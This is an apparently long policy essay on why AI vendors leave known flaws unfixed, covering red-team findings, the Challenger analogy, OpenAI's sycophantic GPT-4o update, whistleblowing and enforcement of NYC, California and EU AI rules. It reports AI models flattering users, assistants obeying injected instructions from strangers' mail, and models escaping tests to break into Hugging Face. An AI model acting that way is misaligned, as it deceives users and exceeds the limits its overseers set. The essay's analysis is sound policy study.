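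Late testing also limits the questions testers can usefully ask. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that red teaming was originally meant to challenge a plan before anyone carried it out, and that testing something already built misses this purpose. A tester who sees only the finished assistant can report that it follows instructions from strangers, but by then the vendor has already decided to let it both read strangers' mail and open shared files.

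Ren and colleagues name three patterns that weaken testing.

| Pattern | What goes wrong | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance | Testers find a serious flaw, and the company refuses to make the change it calls for | A boss hinted that the testers should let the defending team win, to avoid trouble later |
| Inertia | Testers find little, because of how the company has arranged their work and not because the system is safe | Testers who knew how colleagues had trained a model looked for flaws mainly along those lines |
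| Mediocracy | The company fixes the worst cases and stops there | An engineer said her firm aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, since regulators would go after the least |

The clearest case of resistance involved weather-prediction software. The red team broke in and paused sensors linked to the AI system. It also generated entertaining fake reports of weather disasters, which leaders at first thought might promote the product on social media. Later the leaders were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The blue team, which was responsible for defending the system, could not fix the flaw because it lay in the system's architecture, which only someone with authority over the design could have changed.

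This account comes from one tester, and the leaders may have had a good reason to stop an attack that was switching off weather sensors. But stopping it did not remove the flaw. Testers elsewhere also had little power to insist on repairs. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

### Influence without authority

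Staff who work on AI ethics had described similar problems earlier. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that technology companies' ethics policies often did not match what the companies did. Product launches took priority, and colleagues wanted numbers for problems that are hard to measure. Ethics staff had little formal authority, so they had to rely on personal influence, often at some risk to themselves.

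This makes reorganisations, the third problem that Ali and colleagues identify, especially damaging. If a safety specialist can delay a launch only because one product manager trusts her, she loses that power when the manager changes jobs. If she had a formal right to block the release, she would keep it. Reorganisations can also remove the people who remember why a restriction exists, and a new team that sees it only as an inconvenience may then delete it.

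Launch targets can set a manager's interests against the company's. Suppose releasing the assistant in June with a known flaw would cost its vendor $500,000 more than waiting until August. A product manager who gets a $20,000 bonus for a June launch, and who expects to have another job before any leak comes to light, still has a reason to release it in June. That release would be a failure even by the vendor's own calculation of costs and benefits.

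Small interview studies can show that such problems exist and how they arise, but not how common they are. Even if the eleven testers in Ren and colleagues' study who start after the build had come from a random sample of 15, the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 92%. The sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through social networks and asked participants to suggest others. Participants' average age was 26, more than half had under a year's experience, and several were university researchers. Some of the work was also particular to China, such as one expert's testing of a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms. Still, Ali and colleagues found the same conflict with product launches among a different group of workers, so that conflict is probably not limited to the 17 people Ren and colleagues interviewed.

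### How a known danger becomes normal

On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. They feared that the freezing weather would cause the O-rings, the seals in the boosters' joints, to fail. After NASA officials challenged this advice, Morton Thiokol's managers overrode the engineers and approved the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to argue that AI developers are drifting in a similar way.

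NASA had known for years that hot gas was damaging the O-rings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book on the disaster explains why it kept flying. She calls the process the *normalization of deviance*, in which people come to treat a departure from their own safety standards as normal because nothing terrible has followed. At NASA it was a repeating cycle:

1. A sign of danger appeared, such as an eroded O-ring.
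2. Officials formally acknowledged it.
3. Engineers reviewed the evidence.
4. Officials formally accepted the risk.
5. The shuttle flew again.

Each review used the previous one's result as its standard, so the erosion limit could rise a long way in small steps. If every review had accepted 10% more erosion than the last, ten reviews would have raised the limit to 2.6 times the original. NASA engineers tried to solve the problem by adding heat-resistant putty, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, and the shuttle's safe returns suggested that such repairs worked. NASA also waived the requirements for O-rings instead of halting flights to redesign the joint, according to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*.

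The warnings were harder to read at the time than they look now. *System Effects*, a later chapter by Vaughan, describes the signals as mixed, weak or routine. Mixed signals arose because an undamaged flight might follow a damaged one. Signals were weak when the worst cases had unusual causes that seemed unlikely to recur. They became routine when damage happened so often that it seemed to show the machine was working as predicted. NASA stopped flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, but its schedule and budget left no room for a full study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

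Senior officials did not intervene because they depended on the project engineers for their information. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy". Everyone knew about the erosion, but each level of review passed up the conclusion that it was safe to fly. NASA's internal safety staff got their money and authority from the organisation they were checking, and could not run their own tests.

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting damage from falling foam. The Challenger inquiry had recommended a safety office with direct authority over all safety staff, but NASA left each of its centres with its own safety organisation, still funded by the activities it oversaw. Boeing, a major contractor, also lost staff while relocating, and its analysis of the foam problem suffered.

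Vaughan's explanation differs from the economic one, in which a firm may knowingly leave a flaw open because others will bear most of the harm. In normalization, people sincerely believe that the harm is small, and they grow more confident with every uneventful month. Making the company pay for more of the harm would then do less good, because the company would still underestimate how much harm there will be.

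### Does the analogy fit AI agents?

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red in December 2025. Rehberger argues that language models are unreliable, especially when an attacker can influence what they read, so other software should check their output before anything acts on it. Vendors increasingly let agents act without such checks. This usually goes well, so companies become less careful or stop asking a person to approve the agent's actions. Temporary shortcuts become normal practice, and companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for security.

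The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a post about the essay, wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection without headline-grabbing cases of real economic harm. The lack of such cases could also mean that the risk is small. A company that stopped using every product with a theoretical weakness would soon have no software, and one that relaxes a rule after a year of safe use may have learned that the rule was too strict.

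A clean record proves more when there were more chances for something to go wrong. Challenger's last flight came after 24 shuttle launches without a disaster. Even if each launch had carried a 12% chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 5% chance of completing all 24 safely. An AI agent that handles a million ordinary emails without deleting a file has a much better record, at least for accidents of that kind.

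For attacks, the strength of the evidence from a year without a leak depends on the number of attempts, which the vendor may not know. Suppose five people tried to hijack the wholesaler's assistant last year. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of a year without a leak was about 98%. If each had a 10% chance, it was still 59%. A year without a leak is therefore weak evidence that the wholesaler has the safer assistant, and it is a poor guide to future risk if attackers are only beginning to take an interest.

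The historical cases are also a biased sample. Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes because investigators had documented them thoroughly. Companies that tolerate an anomaly for twenty years without harm don't face public inquiries. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases can show how normalization works but not how often it ends in disaster. They also accept that AI failures are harder to measure than an eroded seal, and that AI developers are more aware of their risks than NASA was.

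How a company reached its conclusion would be better evidence. A company that has learned a risk is small should be able to produce attack tests, counts of near misses and an explanation of why the flaw does little damage. NASA could not explain why its O-rings were eroding. It also matters whether the company set its limit before seeing the results, or raised it each time a result exceeded it.

Barkett and colleagues suggest another test, which outsiders can apply to published safety policies. A developer that is learning should change its rules when new safety information arrives, while one that is normalizing danger should loosen them when rivals release something. OpenAI's 2025 clause allowing weaker requirements after a rival's risky release fits normalization, but its tighter isolation of research systems after the Hugging Face break-in fits learning. Two changes at one developer are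 too few to draw a conclusion, but researchers could classify every developer's policy revisions and compare their dates with those of new safety information and rivals' releases.

### What OpenAI's testers noticed

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually frank about how the update came to be released.

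OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before OpenAI released the update, experienced staff talked to the model, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers were already studying related problems. It gave the test results more weight than the staff's impressions and released the update.

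The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it measured whether users were pleased, and a sycophantic model pleases its users. Such a test will tend to show sycophancy as an improvement, so running it on more people would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reported that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found the version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but that it had won the A/B tests because users came back more often. If that report is right, OpenAI overruled a specific finding rather than missing a vague hint. In both accounts, the people who had noticed something wrong could not stop the launch.

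By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see the problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could act quickly because it still had a working older model and because users could see the flaw, whereas a tendency to leak files would have been harder to notice.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as possible grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some releases, and said it would publish known limitations with each update. OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, after researchers raised concerns about its behaviour, is consistent with the first promise. But that model's faults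 showed up in tests, so the case doesn't show whether OpenAI would now stop a launch based only on the concerns of a few experts.

### What executives hear

Bad news often seems not to reach senior executives. That would help explain why, in Cobalt's 2026 survey, 57% of executives but only 15% of practitioners thought their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixes. Cobalt's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 state of pentesting report* attributes the gap to engineering bottlenecks and shortages that leaders may not see.

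The practitioners are probably closer to the truth. In its 2025 report, the Cyentia Institute found that the median flaw took 67 days to resolve, although most organisations set a two-week deadline. Those figures cover all kinds of software, and a few large companies with many slow repairs could account for much of the delay. Even so, they make it seem unlikely that most organisations consistently meet their deadlines.

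Structural secrecy can leave executives misinformed without anyone lying to them. As a small example, suppose a company has ten teams, each with 20 flaws to fix, and a team reports "on target" if it fixes at least 80% on time. Every team fixes 17. The executive sees that all ten teams are on target but doesn't see the 30 overdue flaws that practitioners know about, some of which may be serious.

Part of the gap may come from the survey. Cobalt compared executives and practitioners as groups, not as pairs from the same company, so the executives may have worked at better-run organisations. Executives may also take "consistently" to mean nearly always, while engineers may think a single recent exception rules it out. But these differences would have to be large to explain a 42-point gap.

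### Going outside the company

An employee whose warnings are ignored can take them to a regulator or the press, but may lose a lot by doing so. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Employees will speak up less often than the public would want, because the public would get most of the benefit while the employee bears the personal risk.

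As of August 2026, the United States had no federal law specifically protecting AI whistleblowers, though one had been proposed. More than fifty federal statutes protect whistleblowers, not counting the one for government employees, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), but they typically cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as corporate fraud. Many AI flaws break no law, so an engineer who told a newspaper that the email assistant follows instructions from strangers might be revealing confidential information about a legal product.

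Protection also depends on the employer. It is generally stronger in the public sector, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), but private companies build most of the leading models. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), employees of federal contractors have some protection if they report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". That might cover a report that a model helps people make weapons, but probably not a report that an AI office assistant leaks bank details. States can go further. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

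Companies' own reporting channels are an incomplete substitute. OpenAI's safety framework lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations and says the company will investigate them. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that the framework guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation.

Employees who report problems have reason to fear retaliation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, a range because some cases lacked information. Half had first reported the problem internally, but more than 80% eventually went to an outsider. Beri and Baker drew the cases from lists of well-known whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded. The retaliation rate for ordinary reports may be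 lower, because a firing makes a case more likely to become well known. The lists also omit people who were too afraid to speak.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Her former colleagues may not know which account is true when they decide whether it is safe to raise concerns themselves.

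## Weak enforcement of rules on known risks

An employee who takes a warning to a regulator is counting on the regulator to make the company act. A regulator usually does this by threatening a penalty, which adds a term to the vendor's decision rule. The vendor fixes a flaw when

s × H + q × P > C + F

P is the penalty for leaving the flaw open, and q is the chance that the vendor has to pay it. As before, the vendor's share of the harm is on the left, and the cost of the fix plus lost revenue is on the right.

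The vendor of the email assistant would lose $1 million by blocking shared files while the assistant handles outside mail. It will make that change only if q × P is more than $1 million.

| Chance of a penalty (q) | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million |
| 5% | $20 million |
| 25% | $4 million |
| 100% | $1 million |

The chance of a penalty, q, can be low even when a regulator is trying to enforce the rules. If the regulator learns of a quarter of violations and penalises a fifth of those, q is 5%. If it learned of half of all violations and still penalised a fifth of those, the necessary penalty would fall from $20 million to $10 million.

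Large fines can't always make up for a low q, because a vendor can't pay more than it is worth. Delay also weakens a fine. If the vendor discounts future costs by 10% a year, a $20 million fine five years away has about the same effect as a $12.4 million fine today. To match the effect of an immediate $20 million fine, the regulator would need to threaten about $32 million. But a public finding against a vendor can also drive away customers, so P may be larger than the fine.

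### Duties to disclose and duties to reduce

The threat of a penalty encourages companies to fix a flaw only if they are penalised for leaving it open. Many AI rules instead penalise companies for failing to disclose flaws. If a law made the vendor publish how often prompt injections succeed against its assistant, the vendor could comply by publishing an alarming figure and still change nothing. It would fix the flaw only if enough buyers read the figure and threatened to leave. The restaurant owner, who isn't a buyer, would depend on them to do so.

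A duty to reduce the risk doesn't depend on attentive buyers, but it is harder to enforce than a duty to disclose the risk. Someone has to decide how much protection is enough, which is difficult when nobody can remove the flaw completely. Checking that a company has published a document should be much easier.

| Law | What companies must disclose | What they must do about the risk | Maximum fine |
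|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Results of a yearly bias audit | Nothing under this law | $1,500 per violation per day |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, risk assessments, some incidents | Follow their own framework | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Documents about the model | Assess and reduce serious risks | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

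### New York's law on hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring software to have it independently audited for bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the software. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes the law as the first anywhere to require such audits of commercial systems.

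The auditor compares how often the software advances people from different groups. If it advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, according to a rule of thumb in US employment law. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 has obeyed Local Law 144 and can keep using the software, although it might face action under other laws.

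In late 2023, 155 student investigators searched for audit reports and notices to applicants from 391 employers. They searched as a job applicant would, spending up to half an hour on each employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, they found 14 reports (5%) and 12 notices (4%).

These numbers suggest widespread disobedience but aren't proof of it, because each employer decides whether the law covers its software. Software is covered if, for example, its score counts for more than any other factor in the decision. Suppose two employers use the same program and give its score a weight of 40%. The first gives the interview the other 60%, so the law doesn't apply. The second gives 30% each to the interview and references, so it does. Outsiders can't see these weights, so they can't tell which employer the law covers.

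A missing report may mean that the employer is breaking the law, uses no such software, or has decided that its software falls outside the rules, a problem the study calls "null compliance". Of the 267 employers, 14 published audits, which could be full compliance if only those 14 used covered software, or 10% compliance if 140 did. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and nobody outside those companies could check.

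The students may also have missed some notices because they did not submit applications, and some employers notify people only after they apply. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about employers of lower-paid workers. But the law being new doesn't fully explain the low count. By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) could find only 44 audit reports, and they found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

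Employers with bad results seem to have kept them private. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it.

It can be cheaper for an employer to break the law than to publish a bad ratio. Suppose publishing the ratio would add a 10% chance of a lawsuit that costs the employer $3 million. The expected cost is $300,000. One violation that lasts all year could bring a fine of up to $547,500, but if the chance of a penalty is 5%, the expected fine is at most about $27,000. The true maximum could be much higher, because the law does not specify whether each applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation. Even so, an employer that expects weak enforcement has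 a good reason to take the risk.

New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law was weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible city department's work over the law's first two years. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. These were not proven violations, but if even half were real, the department had missed most of the violations.

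The department also relied on complaints, which often did not reach it. When auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 helpline, staff misrouted 75% of them. Few applicants would have known enough to complain anyway, because those rejected by software see neither their score nor how much it counted.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations could help with null compliance, because an inspector who sees how an employer uses a score can judge whether the law applies. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also commissions a study of how such tools affect employees. The study should produce better information, but it does not make undisclosed audits easier to find.

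Some employers responded to the law by dropping the software. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that this happened even without enforcement, and one employer in *Null Compliance* had stopped using the software for New York jobs. Whether applicants benefited depends on how biased the human recruiters are, and employers don't have to disclose that.

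Illinois has gone further, with amendments to its human rights law that took effect in January 2026. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that the amendments require notice when AI is used in employment decisions and prohibit using it in a discriminatory way. An employer therefore can't comply just by disclosing that its software discriminates.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of the most powerful models. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and review it every year. Before releasing a model, a developer must publish a report on its capabilities, its intended uses and the results of catastrophic risk assessments, according to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?*. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the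 public is in imminent danger.

Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) adds that the law bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about these risks, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

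Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. A developer could commit several violations, and bad publicity might cost it more than the fine, but the fine alone is unlikely to change an expensive decision. Even if the email assistant's vendor were certain to pay $1 million, it would only break even by making the fix. SB 53 also would not help the restaurant owner, because it deals with catastrophic risks.

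California's SB 53 sets no safety standard beyond the one in each developer's own framework. Making developers keep their promises is useful, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. The Future of Life Institute found in its safety index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. These changes may not be a response to SB 53, since competition alone could explain them.

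When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state. A state official said at a hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The law requires reports only for a short list of serious incidents, such as those that kill or injure someone, and it excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. The public found out because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose the break-in.

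Buyers may learn little from the incidents that developers have to report. The state can't release the reports in response to public records requests, and companies can have trade secrets removed from what lawmakers see, according to CalMatters (2025). In 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will start producing its own report on incidents.

The state may also struggle to tell whether developers are obeying the law. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects that the law provides no systematic way to check, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

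OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face incident, but it limited them to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded. A state investigator does not have to accept such conditions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the break-in and said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). Neither statement is a finding that a company broke the law.

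In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. That is plausible, but an audit might not have prevented the break-in, because the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

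### The EU's new powers

The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order developers to reduce risks and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with yearly turnover of $40 billion could face a $1.2 billion fine. Even a 0.1% chance of that fine amounts to an expected loss of $1.2 million, more than the $1 million needed in the email assistant's case. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, which could cost the developer more than the fine.

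Developers' duties under the EU AI Act began in August 2025, but until August 2026 the AI Office could only ask them to cooperate. Lawmakers have delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many hiring tools, until 2027 or 2028, according to the Hellenic Copyright Organization.

The AI Office is small for the job. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Political pressure could also make the EU hesitate to enforce its rules. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

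The AI Office can also settle a case without a fine. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that a developer can offer commitments to reduce a risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. This could get a flaw fixed without years of litigation, but it gives developers less reason to act early. If a fix costs $2 million and a developer that waits has a 5% chance of having to promise it later, waiting costs an average of $100,000. To discourage waiting, the Commission would have to fine some developers even after they offered to fix the problem.

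OpenAI and Anthropic may be the first test of enforcement. Both disclosed that models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

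The companies have a possible defence. The AI Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market, although it does not exempt real-world testing (MLex, 2026). Some lawyers argue that this puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority, because both happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

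It is unclear whether the exemption covers a test that was meant to stay inside a laboratory but didn't. The case for exempting OpenAI looks weaker because one of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company distinguished from a second, "pre-release" model. If Sol was already on the market, only the second model clearly fits the exemption's wording.

There is a good reason to exempt tests, since developers might run fewer of them if they risked a fine whenever one went badly. But Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's test of how well its models could hack. If the exemption ended when a model escaped, it would still protect contained tests and would give developers a reason to pay for better containment.

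### Suits and investigations over visible harm

State attorneys general in the US have begun to sue AI developers. Eight of them sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

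Suing a company for misdescribing its product avoids some of the problems with the newer laws. For example, a court doesn't have to decide whether a hiring score outweighed an interview. Lawsuits can also force a company to hand over internal records, which may show what its staff knew and when. Even before a verdict, other developers may conclude that q is higher than they had assumed.

European regulators have also acted on visible harm. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). From 2 December 2026, EU law also bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Lawmakers passed that ban in the same package that delayed the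 rules for high-risk systems.

The victims in these cases could see what had happened to them, and the public could easily understand it. The restaurant owner, who might never trace a theft to the assistant, would be less likely to get a regulator's attention.

### The case for going slowly

Penalties do less good when regulators make mistakes. Suppose 10 of 100 vendors have broken a rule, and an investigator catches 90% of the guilty but accuses 10% of the innocent. The investigator will accuse nine guilty vendors and nine innocent ones. Hard technical questions and inexperienced staff make such errors more likely.

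Mistaken penalties also weaken the incentive to obey. If the email assistant's vendor faces a 5% chance of a penalty when it leaves the flaw open and a 2% chance when it fixes it, the fix lowers the chance by only three percentage points. The penalty would then have to exceed about $33 million, instead of $20 million, to make the fix worth its cost.

A heavy penalty can also push a vendor to make a repair that costs more than the harm it prevents. A regulator would need to understand the product well to know when not to intervene.

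*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues for building rules gradually, because acting too early may lock in ineffective policies and waiting may leave people unprotected. The report presents California's SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for better rules, but says the state must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it hears about serious incidents. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports, which gives them relevant experience but also an interest in how readers judge the law.

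This is a good argument for starting with modest fines, but collecting evidence requires companies to report what happened, and SB 53 did not require a report on the year's best-known incident. Waiting also affects what developers expect. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". A developer that sees no penalties in that time may reasonably plan on a low q.

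A shortage of experts also explains less of New York's failure than one might expect. The department did not use its own enforcement workbook when it reviewed companies, and it did not consult the city's technology office about possible violations. It could have done both, and made sure the helpline sent complaints to the right place, without hiring anyone who understood machine learning.

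## Measures that change the incentives

A vendor fixes a flaw when s × H + q × P is greater than C + F, so a measure has to change at least one of those terms to affect the vendor's decision. Better enforcement raises q. Most other proposals raise s, the vendor's share of the harm, by making losses easier to notice, trace or recover. A few lower C or help the fix win sales.

### Publication deadlines

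A researcher who gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it raises s, because customers who read about the flaw may leave. Statistical evidence shows that vendors respond to publication, though it comes from ordinary software rather than AI. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) combined records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to see how disclosing a flaw affected the time vendors took to patch it.

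Disclosing a software flaw made vendors 137% more likely to patch it, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. The 137% must refer to the chance of a patch in a given period, since a 50% chance of ever patching couldn't rise that much. For example, if a vendor had a 2% chance of releasing a patch on any given day while the flaw was secret, disclosure would raise it to about 4.7%. Half of such flaws would then be patched within 14 days instead of 34. Vendors were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, perhaps because CERT/CC had better lines of communication with them.

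The disclosed flaws were not chosen at random, so differences between flaws could explain part of the effect. The data are also at least twenty years old. Still, the finding fits with *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010), which compared flaws shared by different numbers of vendors. A vendor's patching time depended on how many rivals, and how many companies in other markets, had the same flaw. One likely reason is that the first company to patch a shared flaw draws attention to it in the other companies' products.

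Publication also informs attackers, so the length of the deadline matters. Suppose attackers who discover an unpublished flaw cause $10,000 of harm a day, and publication raises this to $100,000 a day until there is a patch. If a vendor under no pressure takes 200 days to release a patch, the harm totals $2 million. If a 90-day deadline gets the patch out on day 90, the harm is $900,000. But if the vendor still needs more than 101 days, the harm exceeds $2 million, which is worse than having no deadline. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, which models the best time to publish, adds that the deadline affects the quality of a patch as well as its speed.

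Disclosure deadlines can leave customers exposed before a fix is ready and can encourage superficial fixes. Both problems are worse for AI. Microsoft took five months to fix EchoLeak, so a strict 90-day deadline would have exposed customers for about two months unless it had led Microsoft to finish sooner. Prompt injection in general will never have a complete patch. A rushed vendor can also add a filter that blocks the researcher's exact wording and announce that it has met the deadline.

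Deadlines should work better for the parts of an AI product that a vendor controls, such as permissions and default settings. A researcher could announce that the email assistant opens shared files while reading strangers' mail and explain how to turn this off, without publishing a message that exploits it. The wholesaler could then protect itself even if the vendor did nothing. Cursor fixed its flaw after Mindgard warned that it would publish, which suggests that deadlines can get AI companies to act too, but that flaw was an ordinary one with a known fix.

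### Who should pay when an AI system is wrong

Liability raises s more directly by making someone compensate the victims. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) ask whether the developer or the professional who relied on its system should pay.

In one model, a physician or other professional uses advice from an AI system to choose between a safe treatment and a risky one. When the system has sound information, its advice is right, but otherwise it is no better than a coin toss. The physician can pay to check the advice, which exposes some of the baseless recommendations. The developer can pay to make the system reliable more often, but the physician can't see whether it has done so.

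A physician who is liable for the harm will check whenever checking is worthwhile. But the developer has no reason to improve its system, because it pays for none of the harm and can't charge more for an improvement that nobody can see. If the developer is liable instead, it invests in improving the system, although less than would be best for everyone, and the physician has less reason to check.

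The table applies the model's formulas to one of De Chiara and colleagues' numerical cases, in which a mistake does little damage to the physician's reputation. Reliability is the share of the time that the system has sound information before the developer improves it.

| Reliability | Physician liable | Developer liable | Better rule overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 14% | She doesn't rely on it | The developer doesn't sell it | No difference |
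| 14% to 65% | She uses it and checks | If sold, more reliable but unchecked | Physician pays |
| 65% to 89% | She uses it and checks | More reliable but unchecked | Developer pays |
| Above 89% | She uses it without checking | More reliable but unchecked | Developer pays |

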